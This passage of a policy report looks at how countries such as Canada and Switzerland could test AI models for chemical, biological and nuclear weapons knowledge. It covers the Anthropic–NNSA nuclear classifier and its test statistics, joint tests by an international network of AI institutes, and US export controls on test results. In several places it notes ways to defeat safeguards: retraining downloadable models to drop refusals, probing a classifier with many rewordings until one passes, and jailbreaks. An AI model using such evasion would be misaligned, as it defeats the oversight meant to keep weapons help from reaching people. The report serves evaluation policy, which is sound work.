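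The Apertus technical report describes safety tests for toxic and biased text and for willingness to comply with harmful requests. Refusals offer limited protection in a model that anyone can download, because a skilled user can retrain it to comply. The model's knowledge matters more, and a test of willingness can't measure it. That requires questions with a checked answer key, like those in the Virology Capabilities Test. Spiez could help write a similar test for chemistry.

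It is unclear whether Spiez or Swiss hacking experts have tested Apertus or any other language model in this way. Some of those experts work very close to Apertus's developers, as the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus has offices at both ETH Zurich and EPFL. Its researchers also helped to edit a 2024 book on language models in cybersecurity. Spiez belongs to the defence ministry too, but the two universities come under the ministry for economic affairs, education and research, so a Swiss assessment would need the consent of both ministries.

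Switzerland is also at a disadvantage because it was not among the ten members that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada listed for the international network of institutes. A foreign institute with a chemistry test to share would have no obvious Swiss counterpart.

### Why the testers can't reach the experts

The most basic obstacle is the lack of a mandate. A laboratory director who lends a chemist to an AI project has to justify it to a ministry that pays for detectors, protective equipment and treaty work. If nobody has told the laboratory to test AI models, it is safer for the director to refuse. French testers have an advantage because the SGDSN is close to the prime minister and leads both INESIA and the meetings with the DGA. The Canadian institute belongs to the industry ministry, which can't give orders to CSE or Suffield. The prime minister or cabinet could solve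 this with a written instruction that states the experts' task and who is responsible for it.

Clearance is harder to fix because it takes time and excludes some people altogether. Much of the Canadian institute's research goes through CIFAR to academics, including some who aren't Canadian. A CSE specialist could attend their seminar but couldn't tell them which of their assumptions conflicted with secret reporting. A handful of cleared staff inside the institute could read the reporting, discuss it with CSE and choose unclassified questions for the academics to work on, so that not every academic would need clearance. The staff would have to take care that their choice of questions didn't reveal a secret, and under the consent rule they might have to check with an ally first.

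Pay causes less trouble when the state already employs the expert. An institute that recruits a weapons scientist has to offer a salary, but one that borrows a scientist for a month can leave their salary unchanged. The lending laboratory still loses a month's work, so it will want money for a replacement. Pay is a serious problem when hiring people who understand both the weapons and the newest models, because AI companies want them too. Even the British institute relies partly on its recruits' sense of public duty.

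Competing duties may be the hardest obstacle to overcome, as ANSSI's workload shows. An instruction from the prime minister doesn't give the agency's staff more time, and they will postpone a model test if they are dealing with an attack on a hospital. Defence laboratories have quieter periods than incident responders, but they also have to be ready for emergencies. The chemists who would grade a model's answers are also needed to analyse suspicious samples when they arrive.

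A first test would take a modest amount of time. If writing and checking one good question takes a specialist ten hours, which is only a guess, a set of 100 would take 1,000 hours, or a little over half a year's work for one person. At 15 minutes an answer, a chemist could mark 100 answers in 25 hours, so grading each new model would take most of a working week. Suffield or Spiez could probably manage that several times a year if someone asked and paid for the time. Trials with volunteers would take far longer, but universities could run most of those and send the laboratory only the plans that need expert review.

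Defence scientists would also need help from AI specialists. They know how a weapon works and how to detect it, but they may not know how a novice phrases a question or how a model's answers change when someone keeps pressing it. A chemist who asks one precise question may conclude too early that a model is harmless. INESIA and the Canadian institute have people who know how to question a model persistently, and it would probably be most productive for one of them to work alongside the chemist.

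## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear agency

Canada or Switzerland would need help from a nuclear-armed state to test what a model knows about nuclear weapon design. One American project shows how such a state can turn some of its secret knowledge into a tool outsiders can use. In 2024 and 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, helped Anthropic build a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories. The classifier flags conversations in which a user of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, may be looking for help with a nuclear weapon.

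### The law on nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on producing the special nuclear material they need, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The secrecy applies even to information that a private citizen works out. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from interviews and public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

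If an engineer at an AI company asks a model how to design a nuclear weapon and the answer is correct, the engineer may be looking at restricted data without knowing it. A cleared weapons scientist would recognize it, but couldn't lawfully tell the engineer which parts were right.

Article I of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) from helping any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article II, the other members promise not to seek or receive such help. The United States could still warn Canada that a model is dangerous. But an answer key that marks which design advice is correct is itself a form of design advice, so neither government could treat it as ordinary test questions.

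Britain is the main exception. It exchanges information on weapon design with the United States under the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act that summer to allow this, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own nuclear weapons. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance doesn't apply to Britain, because it is one of the five recognised nuclear powers. British officials can therefore discuss a model's answers on weapon design with American colleagues in far more detail than German or Japanese officials could, but would need American consent to pass on what they learned.

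### From secret tests to a list that Anthropic could read

Anthropic dates its formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024. The red-teaming began that April, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The NNSA's specialists tested Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a model this advanced in such an environment before. Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use.

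Another country would need computers approved for secret work before its own weapons scientists could begin. The United States is still expanding its facilities. In June, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud service for secret restricted data, also with Amazon.

After about a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began working on safeguards. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier that works much like an email spam filter.

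Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

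The NNSA therefore used secret knowledge at two points, when it wrote the indicators and when it checked the labels, and both times it could choose how much to reveal. Calling a prompt harmful gives away much less than explaining why. But someone who could submit thousands of slightly different prompts and get a verdict on each would gradually learn where the secret boundary between harmful and harmless prompts lies, so the NNSA would have to be careful about who gets to ask and how often.

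### What the test figures imply

In a preliminary test on artificial conversations, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. It labeled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as harmless, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Anthropic didn't publish the numbers of worrying and harmless prompts, but readers can work out the proportions. With no false alarms, every wrong label was a worrying prompt that the classifier missed. Wrong labels made up 3.8% of all prompts, while misses made up 5.2% of the worrying ones. If *p* is the share of prompts that were worrying, then:

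0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were worrying (between 71% and 75%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). In a set of 300, that is about 219 worrying prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 81 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance (0.963^80) of getting all 80 right. By the usual statistical standard, a perfect score is therefore compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to nearly 4%. The detection rate was measured on more prompts, and its plausible range is about 91% to 97%.

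Even these ranges may be too narrow. They are valid only if each prompt is an independent test, but Anthropic generated the prompts from a set of examples, so many probably resembled one another. Anthropic also doesn't make clear whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to adjust the classifier.

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because very few real users are trying to build a weapon. There is no public figure, so suppose that ten of every 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are worrying. At the tested detection rate, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them and raise the following false alarms.

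| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 3,700 | 1 in 390 |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 1 in 2 |

Reviewers could read a hundred harmless flagged conversations to find the dangerous ones, but after several thousand they would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. The published test doesn't show which of these situations reviewers would face. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

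The overall accuracy of 96.2% is even less informative, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A useless program that never flagged a conversation would still be correct on about 99.99% of the 100,000 imaginary conversations.

### Results after deployment

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic used a second tool, which correctly identified these as discussions of current affairs by reviewing several flagged conversations together for context.

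Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts that some of its own red-teamers put to Claude without knowing the classifier was running. This is a reasonable check that the software works in the live system, but weaker evidence about real attackers, who would try to make their questions look innocent. Anthropic's account gives no figures for how many alarms the classifier raises in real traffic or how many are false.

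### What the classifier doesn't measure

A classifier labels conversations, so it can't show what a model can do. It might flag a user who is talking to a model that knows nothing useful, and it might miss a very capable model giving real help in a conversation that looks like coursework.

The NNSA's red-teaming comes much closer to a dangerous-capability assessment, but its results are secret. In 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. In its early 2026 safety document for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't publish the results. The company gets only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the NNSA and doesn't run its own tests for nuclear risks.

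Anthropic's more recent publications contain little about nuclear risk, so a foreign ministry could learn almost nothing from them about whether the newest Claude models could help someone build a nuclear bomb. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July version of Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but has no separate threshold for nuclear ones. Anthropic's summary of risk findings for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise covers chemical and biological weapons and the risks of autonomous AI. Yet Anthropic has proposed a framework for federal law that would require developers to publish how they assess radiological and nuclear harms too.

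### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, told *WIRED* in October 2025 that a model trained without secret nuclear information probably had little dangerous knowledge to reveal. So if the NNSA's testers found nothing alarming, Khlaaf argued, this didn't prove that their questions had been thorough. Khlaaf said that a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be inadequate, and also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, prepares for future risks.

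Outsiders can't settle the argument about the red-teaming while the results are secret. The criticism is less convincing as a criticism of the classifier, because the NNSA's specialists know what a weapon-maker has to find out and could write good indicators whether or not Claude can supply that information.

Khlaaf may also overestimate the importance of secret training data. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to weapons secrets to design a bomb from public sources. They took about three years, and the laboratory's experts reportedly judged the design credible. A model with the skills of a good physicist might also produce a credible design from public sources, although its user would still lack the nuclear material.

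### What a foreign developer could receive

In its announcement, Anthropic called the project a blueprint that "any AI developer" could use "in partnership with NNSA". It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and the founding companies that Axios names are all American. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. This is plausible for the software, but a company can't check the labels unless the NNSA agrees to help.

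Anthropic doesn't say whether its offer includes foreign companies. There is no public sign that Mistral, Cohere or any other developer outside the United States has been offered the indicators or the classifier. If the American government decided to help one, it would have to choose what to hand over.

| What the developer gets | What it could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The list of indicators | Build its own classifier and adapt it to other languages | The list reveals the most about what worries American experts |
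| The classifier | Flag conversations without knowing the reasons | Anyone with a copy could try different wordings until one got past it |
| A verdict on its model | Decide whether to release the model or restrict it | The developer has to take the NNSA's word |

The indicators would be the most useful, but a French or Korean team might not be allowed to read a list that Anthropic's team can. Anthropic doesn't name the classification level, and the United States would have to consent before anyone passed the list on. Each new recipient would also make a leak more likely, and weapon-makers would learn from a leaked list which subjects to avoid mentioning.

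The classifier could run on American computers, which would make it harder to copy. But a foreign developer would then have to send its users' conversations to the United States, and many European customers would object. A classifier also does little to prevent misuse of a model like Switzerland's Apertus, because people who download the model can run it without the classifier.

A verdict would suit downloadable models better. The NNSA could test Apertus in its own secure facilities without help from the Swiss. To test one of Mistral's closed models, American officials would need the company to give them access, possibly including a copy of the model. Even a verdict reveals something, since a warning about a model's weapon-design advice implies that some of the advice is right. The NNSA could limit this by giving one overall rating without examples. Arms inspectors have worked on a similar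 problem, using devices that measure something secret and show only an agreed result.

A foreign developer without cleared staff could measure the classifier's false alarms on its own, and more thoroughly than in the published test, by collecting several thousand questions from physics students, hospital staff and people following the news. It couldn't measure how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed, because a weapons specialist would have to confirm which test prompts were dangerous. It also couldn't tell if the NNSA's labels were wrong or out of date.

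### Depending on the NNSA

The NNSA's help also depends on American politics. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) pointed to the classifier project as one of the agency's links with the company. Other parts of the government have worked with Anthropic since then, but it is not publicly clear what happened to the nuclear partnership. A foreign company in a similar dispute would have less influence in Washington than Anthropic does.

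A government that gets no American help could still write a cruder list of indicators. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which about 50 governments coordinate their export rules, publishes lists of sensitive materials and equipment. Customs officers and safeguards inspectors know what a suspicious enquiry looks like. Civilian specialists are also paying attention to AI. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting in California in April at which more than 100 experts discussed AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons. A classifier based on all this knowledge could catch some attempts to obtain nuclear material, but its builders wouldn't know what it missed on weapon design.

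France is the only European Union country that could repeat the whole project at home. Its own weapon designers could test Mistral's models in secret and write indicators that the company would be allowed to read. French law would decide who could see the list, and the United States would have no say as long as the list contained no American secrets. France could also give verdicts on German or Dutch models, but the treaty would bar it, as it bars the United States, from explaining those verdicts in any detail that helped with weapon design.

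## Joint tests by the international network of institutes

Ten institutes already test AI models together, using only material that all of them are allowed to see. They form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST. Germany takes part only through the EU's AI Office.

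The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members changed the name after a meeting in San Diego. Britain also became the network's coordinator at that meeting. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. In February, NIST (2026) wrote that the American institute would use the network's discussions to promote US interests as well as good measurement.

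### Three published exercises

The network has published three joint exercises. The European Commission gives their dates and places.

| Exercise | Leaders | Subject | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | General knowledge, invented facts, performance in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta |
| Paris, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (hacking) | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests |
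| Vancouver, July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), Britain (hacking) | AI agents | Two unnamed models in each part |

The first was a small pilot. The three leaders did the testing, and the other members gave "input" that the published report doesn't describe.

The language tests of February 2025 were much larger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, and a third model graded the answers. Institutes in other countries then checked the grades in languages their staff spoke.

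Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. In Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. An institute that tests for weapons risks only in English could likewise miss help that a model gives in Korean.

France's institute graded the answers in French, some of which came from Mistral's model. But Vij and colleagues don't say which results belong to which model, so a French reader can't use the published report to judge Mistral's safeguards.

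### The hacking tests of July 2025

The hacking part of the third exercise best shows what members learn from one another. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models, labelled E and F. The three testers used two public sets of capture-the-flag challenges, Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 tasks and proved much easier.

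The three institutes first agreed on common settings. Each model got ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and tools for running commands and Python programs. A full round for both models took 2,380 attempts. The institutes then varied different settings, one at a time. They changed the instructions, removed a tool, doubled the token limit and tried several values of the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. Staff from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

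The choice of challenges affected the success rate most. New instructions made no significant difference, and neither did removing a single tool, because the models found workarounds. But these workarounds increased token use, which rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other on Intercode without the Python tool.

Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. An institute that tried each task only once would therefore have got a score that depended partly on chance. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a small institute could have halved its computing bill without losing much precision.

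Doubling Model E's token limit on Cybench produced almost no extra successes. The model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but it had been using them unproductively. These numbers are now dated, because the limit in the Kimi K3 tests a year later was 40 times as high. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* draws a more lasting lesson from the result, which is to find the point where extra tokens stop helping a comparable model and set the limit beyond it.

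According to UK AISI, the models ran into faults in the practice computers, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved, but the faults may have lowered the scores. A tester who read only the scores, not the transcripts, wouldn't have noticed the faults.

The published accounts also contradict each other. According to Seah and colleagues, Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F was unaffected, but UK AISI's summary reverses the two. Seah and colleagues' full report is probably right, since it explains that Model F had extra settings that limited the variety of its output. Outsiders can't repeat the test to check, because they don't know which models E and F are.

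### Why there is no joint weapons test

None of the three published exercises tested CBRN risk. The members haven't explained the omission directly, but their documents suggest some reasons.

The joint exercises were mainly about how to test models. UK AISI writes that the aim in July 2025 was to understand problems in testing agents, with less emphasis on what the models could do. Public hacking puzzles and invented fraud cases are good enough for studying test methods, and a mistake with them does little harm.

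The way the members work also makes weapons tests difficult. Singapore put the prompts for the second exercise in a public software repository, and translators and graders in many countries had to read them. The members couldn't have handled questions about nerve agents this way. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which wants to restrict such questions to vetted recipients, suggests that members of the network are well placed to hold private test sets. Private sets would suit a weapons test, but the members would first have to agree on who may see which questions.

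By early 2026, the network's institutes had not agreed on what information to share with each other. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published that February, lists this as an unresolved question and says it will probably cause more difficulty for tests of dangerous capabilities than for public tests. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, had already proposed that the UK and US institutes sort their information into what they share with the network, what they withhold and what they decide on case by case.

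The first guidance document from the network (NAAIMES), *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), doesn't help much with weapons either. It covers tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, assessments that need subject experts, how to write new tests and how to interpret results. These are the parts of a dangerous-capability assessment that a middle power most needs help with. The network may cover some of them later, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), written after a meeting in Seoul, names AI agents as the next priority.

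As of October 2026, the network had published no joint exercise since July 2025. Pairs of members have been more active. The American and British assessment of Kimi K3 comes closest to a joint weapons-related test since the Vancouver exercise, but it covered only hacking.

The other known agreements are less specific. Canada and Britain set up a $1 million partnership in July 2025, but it funds research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, according to the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The Cabinet Office didn't mention weapons tests when it announced the partnership that the two countries renewed in October 2026, although using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports would make such tests easier to arrange.

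Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. According to the Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026), 30 people took part, and the Korean side presented its red-teaming of models that handle several media, such as text and images. The two countries are not known to have jointly tested models for weapons knowledge. Governments might well keep such a test secret, so the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that none has taken place.

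### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Taking part in a joint test doesn't necessarily teach an institute to run one. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record what each member did in each exercise. They made 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third, which the United States didn't join.

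They distinguish two kinds of control. An institute has design authority if it decides what to test, writes the tasks or sets the scoring rules. It has infrastructure authority if it controls the resources needed to run the test, including computers, data, funding and access to the model. An institute with only design authority can write an excellent test but still has to ask someone else to run it.

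The countries that led each exercise also ran the models. Britain and Singapore led and ran tests in all three exercises, the United States did so in the first, and Japan did so in the second. Australia ran tests in the second and third exercises without leading either, and France, South Korea and the AI Office ran some in the third. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs.

In the second exercise, Kenya's staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and provided the grading rules. Of the four institutes that helped design the third exercise without leading it, only Kenya's didn't run any models.

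Canada's role was similar, although it is rich and has its own AI industry. It translated prompts, graded answers, wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and helped study the hacking transcripts. Wealth alone doesn't explain which institutes ran the models. Canada may have had the computers to run them but preferred to contribute its linguists. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from documents whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative.

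The public reports have other weaknesses as evidence. The exercises' leaders wrote much of them and may have described their own work more fully than others', so "none recorded" means only that no one mentioned any. The reports also disagree about basic facts, such as who led the third exercise. The network's page on the Australian government's website lists Japan among the leaders, while UK AISI names only Singapore and Britain.

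Some of the classifications are debatable too. Adan and colleagues count an institute's own variations on a test as a design contribution, and they credit the AI Office with no design contribution in the third exercise. But Seah and colleagues report that each of the three institutes running the hacking tests varied different settings. The AI Office may have devised its own variations or run ones it was assigned.

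The study's broader conclusion, that institutes need to control the infrastructure to be independent, is also partly true by definition. Adan and colleagues themselves point out that they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their evidence is more useful as a list of who has practised which tasks.

### What the members gain

Of the four ingredients of an assessment, joint testing has given members some of the facilities and given one kind of specialist some experience. The members used free software, mainly Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, which they can keep using at home. Even the leaders used the American institute's version of Cybench in the third exercise. But the exercises didn't give anyone a laboratory or a permanent supply of computing time.

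The exercises benefited AI researchers and people who can grade a model's answers in their own language, but gave them no reason to work with weapons scientists. The members did not receive a threat model for a weapons attack, because Singapore chose its risks from published research and common real-world cases. The exercises had answer keys for hacking puzzles that were already public, but none for CBRN weapons.

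This may still be what most members need first. A secret answer key is of little use to an institute that tries each question only once, sets the token limit too low or overlooks a broken practice computer, because any of these mistakes could make a dangerous model look safe. Suffield's chemists or France's weapon designers couldn't correct them, so the AI testers have to learn to avoid them, and public material is the safest to practise on.

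Working together also builds contacts. If a Canadian tester gets a strange result from a Cohere model, it helps to know whom to ask in London and to have used the same software. Britain and Canada had taken part in joint exercises before they agreed in 2026 to explore staff exchanges. But they were already close allies and had signed an AI safety agreement before the network existed, so the exercises may not have made much difference.

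Australia's experience suggests that smaller members can do more than grade answers. The country had no institute of its own until 2026, but it ran hacking tests in July 2025 with help from the national science agency's data research group, a university, a nonprofit and two small companies. Canada has comparable researchers.

The opposing argument is that members can take part for years and remain dependent. They learn to translate and grade while the leaders learn to build and run the whole test. When the exercise ends, Kenya keeps the credit for its tasks but has no documented right to keep using the platform. The leaders' tools may also work worst for the members with the least control over them. In the third exercise, the grades given by models differed from those given by humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could spot the errors in Kiswahili, but Singapore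 controlled the grading instructions. India, where most speakers of Hindi and Telugu live, isn't a member of the network.

This dependence looks fairly easy to escape for public tests. Moonshot is free, the prompts from the second exercise are online, and anyone can download some of the models. Kenya can presumably rerun the tasks its own staff wrote without permission, but it needs computers and engineers, which other members or a development agency could pay for.

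The argument is much stronger for weapons tests. If Britain led a joint test on chemical weapons, it might keep the questions on its own secure computers, run the models there and send the other members a summary. A member that had only graded answers before would struggle to challenge the result. It might not know to ask, for example, how many attempts the model got or whether anyone had read the transcripts.

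Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. The network could start more simply by having each member run one complete hacking test on its own machines. At the settings used in July 2025, a full round would need at most about 6 billion tokens, which a national computing centre could probably handle. Canada could use one of Cohere's models and compare its results with Britain's.

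Even a leading institute can lose access to the models it wants to test. The Trump administration asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's institute new models before release. It reversed that decision in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

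## American export controls on test results and on models

The Trump administration only asked developers not to show new models to Britain's institute, but it also has legal powers over what foreign testers can learn. Export law can require American experts to get a licence before discussing certain weapons-related test results with a foreigner. In June 2026 the government also used export law to bar all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

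### The two rule books

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department enforces the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. A separate, stricter secrecy law covers nuclear weapon design.

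*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, by the American lawyers Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), applies both the EAR and ITAR to tests of AI models. The EAR control unpublished knowledge of how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. ITAR controls biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, and the technical data on them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the EAR don't apply to items that only the State Department controls. A single fact should therefore fall under at most one of the two, but a long test report can contain some facts controlled by the EAR and others controlled by ITAR.

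Under the deemed-export rule, an American who shows controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. For example, if a red-teamer in Washington emails controlled results to a British colleague in California, that counts as an export to Britain.

To decide a person's country, the EAR use the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas ITAR counts every citizenship the person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes British. The EAR treat that person as British, even if they still have an Indian passport. Because ITAR would also treat them as Indian, an American tester may need to know every citizenship a colleague has held before sharing a file.

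The EAR and ITAR both exempt information that is already public. The EAR exemption for "published" information covers almost anything that people can freely read and pass on, including websites. ITAR's "public domain" exemption is narrower and covers only information available through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. The same web page could therefore be exempt under the EAR but not under ITAR.

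A model trained on public sources can still produce answers that aren't public information. Khawam and Schnabel's Just Security article, *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, gives two reasons. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no publication contains, and it gives its answer to one user rather than publishing it. Their employer, the Law Reform Institute, asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information that probably falls under ITAR in at least one category, although nobody built anything to check the answers.

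If an American model gives a foreign institute export-controlled information during testing, the company that runs the model has probably made an export before anyone writes a report. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards) wouldn't automatically excuse the company, because civil penalties don't depend on intent. Developers often switch off safeguards for government testers, which makes such answers more likely.

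### One report and three scientists

Suppose an American firm has tested a new model for biological risk and wants to send its report to three government scientists, one each from Canada, Singapore and Britain. The report contains overall scores, quotations from journals and some of the model's answers. A few answers include unpublished know-how on producing pathogens listed in the EAR, and an appendix covers agents modified for military use. Roughly these rules would apply whether the firm emailed the report abroad or showed it to the scientists in California.

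| Part of the report | Canadian | Singaporean | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without technical detail | Probably no licence | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
| Quotations from journals | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Know-how on most listed pathogens and toxins (EAR) | No licence | Licence, unless an exception applies | No licence |
| Know-how on two particular toxins (EAR) | Licence, unless an exception applies | Licence, unless an exception applies | Licence, unless an exception applies |
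| Agents modified for military use (ITAR) | State Department approval | State Department approval | State Department approval |

The Canadian has an easier path than the Singaporean because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls on materials and knowledge that could help a chemical or biological weapons programme. Its members are 42 countries and the European Union, according to the Federal Register (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets Americans share most of the controlled biological technology with members without a licence. Until a rule change that the Commerce Department announced in December 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), listed pathogens, toxins and the related technology required a licence for every destination. Two toxins still do, and BIS's *§ 742.2 Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons* lists Canada, Britain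 and Australia among the countries for which exporters need a licence.

Singapore isn't on the older list of Australia Group members in the University of Washington's *Australia Group Countries AG*, and it hasn't joined the group since. The firm might still be able to use License Exception GOV, which covers a foreign ministry or agency that works with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons. The information has to be for the recipient government's official use. A scientist in Singapore's defence ministry might qualify, but it is less clear that a civilian AI institute would, since testing a commercial model may not count as a biodefence programme.

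If the exception doesn't apply, the firm has to ask BIS for a licence, which can take a month or more. A Singaporean expert who had to wait that long could have missed all of SecureBio's three-week test of GPT-6.2 Astra. A licence can cover several years of repeated sharing with named people, so a firm that expects to need the expert again could apply in advance.

The British scientist can read the EAR material as easily as the Canadian, but not the appendix. The United States has relaxed both sets of rules for its closest military partners. Mondaq's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade* describes how it did so for Britain and Australia, and ITAR also has an exemption for Canada. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these exemptions exclude controlled information on biological agents, probably because they exist to speed up trade in equipment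 that allies use together, such as aircraft and submarines. No ally may lawfully have a biological weapon, so the State Department had no such trade to speed up, and it presumably didn't consider that an ally might need the information to test an AI model.

None of the scientists can freely pass on the controlled parts. If the Canadian forwards the pathogen material to Singapore, American law treats this as a re-export and may require another licence. That would complicate any joint weapons test by the international network of institutes, because neither Kenya nor Singapore, one of its most active members, belongs to the Australia Group.

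The firm could avoid most export-control problems by sending everyone a short version of the test results, with only the scores and a general warning. This might be enough for a minister deciding whether to worry about the model. It would be much less useful to a specialist who wants to improve an answer key, because the firm would have removed the answers the specialist needs.

These rules apply to American information. If Canadian virologists write their own questions and test a Cohere model in Toronto, they don't need a licence from BIS. The rules do apply if a tester hires an American contractor, as the European Commission has done for its CBRN tests. The EU belongs to the Australia Group, so SecureBio can probably discuss most of its biological work with officials in Brussels without a licence, but it would need one for anything that ITAR covers.

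Hiring individual Americans doesn't fully avoid export controls either. The EAR prohibit US citizens anywhere in the world from providing a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. An American red-teamer at a foreign institute might worry that getting a model to describe such a weapon counts as assistance. Bloomfield and colleagues think it shouldn't count, but BIS hasn't said so explicitly.

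### Proposed reforms

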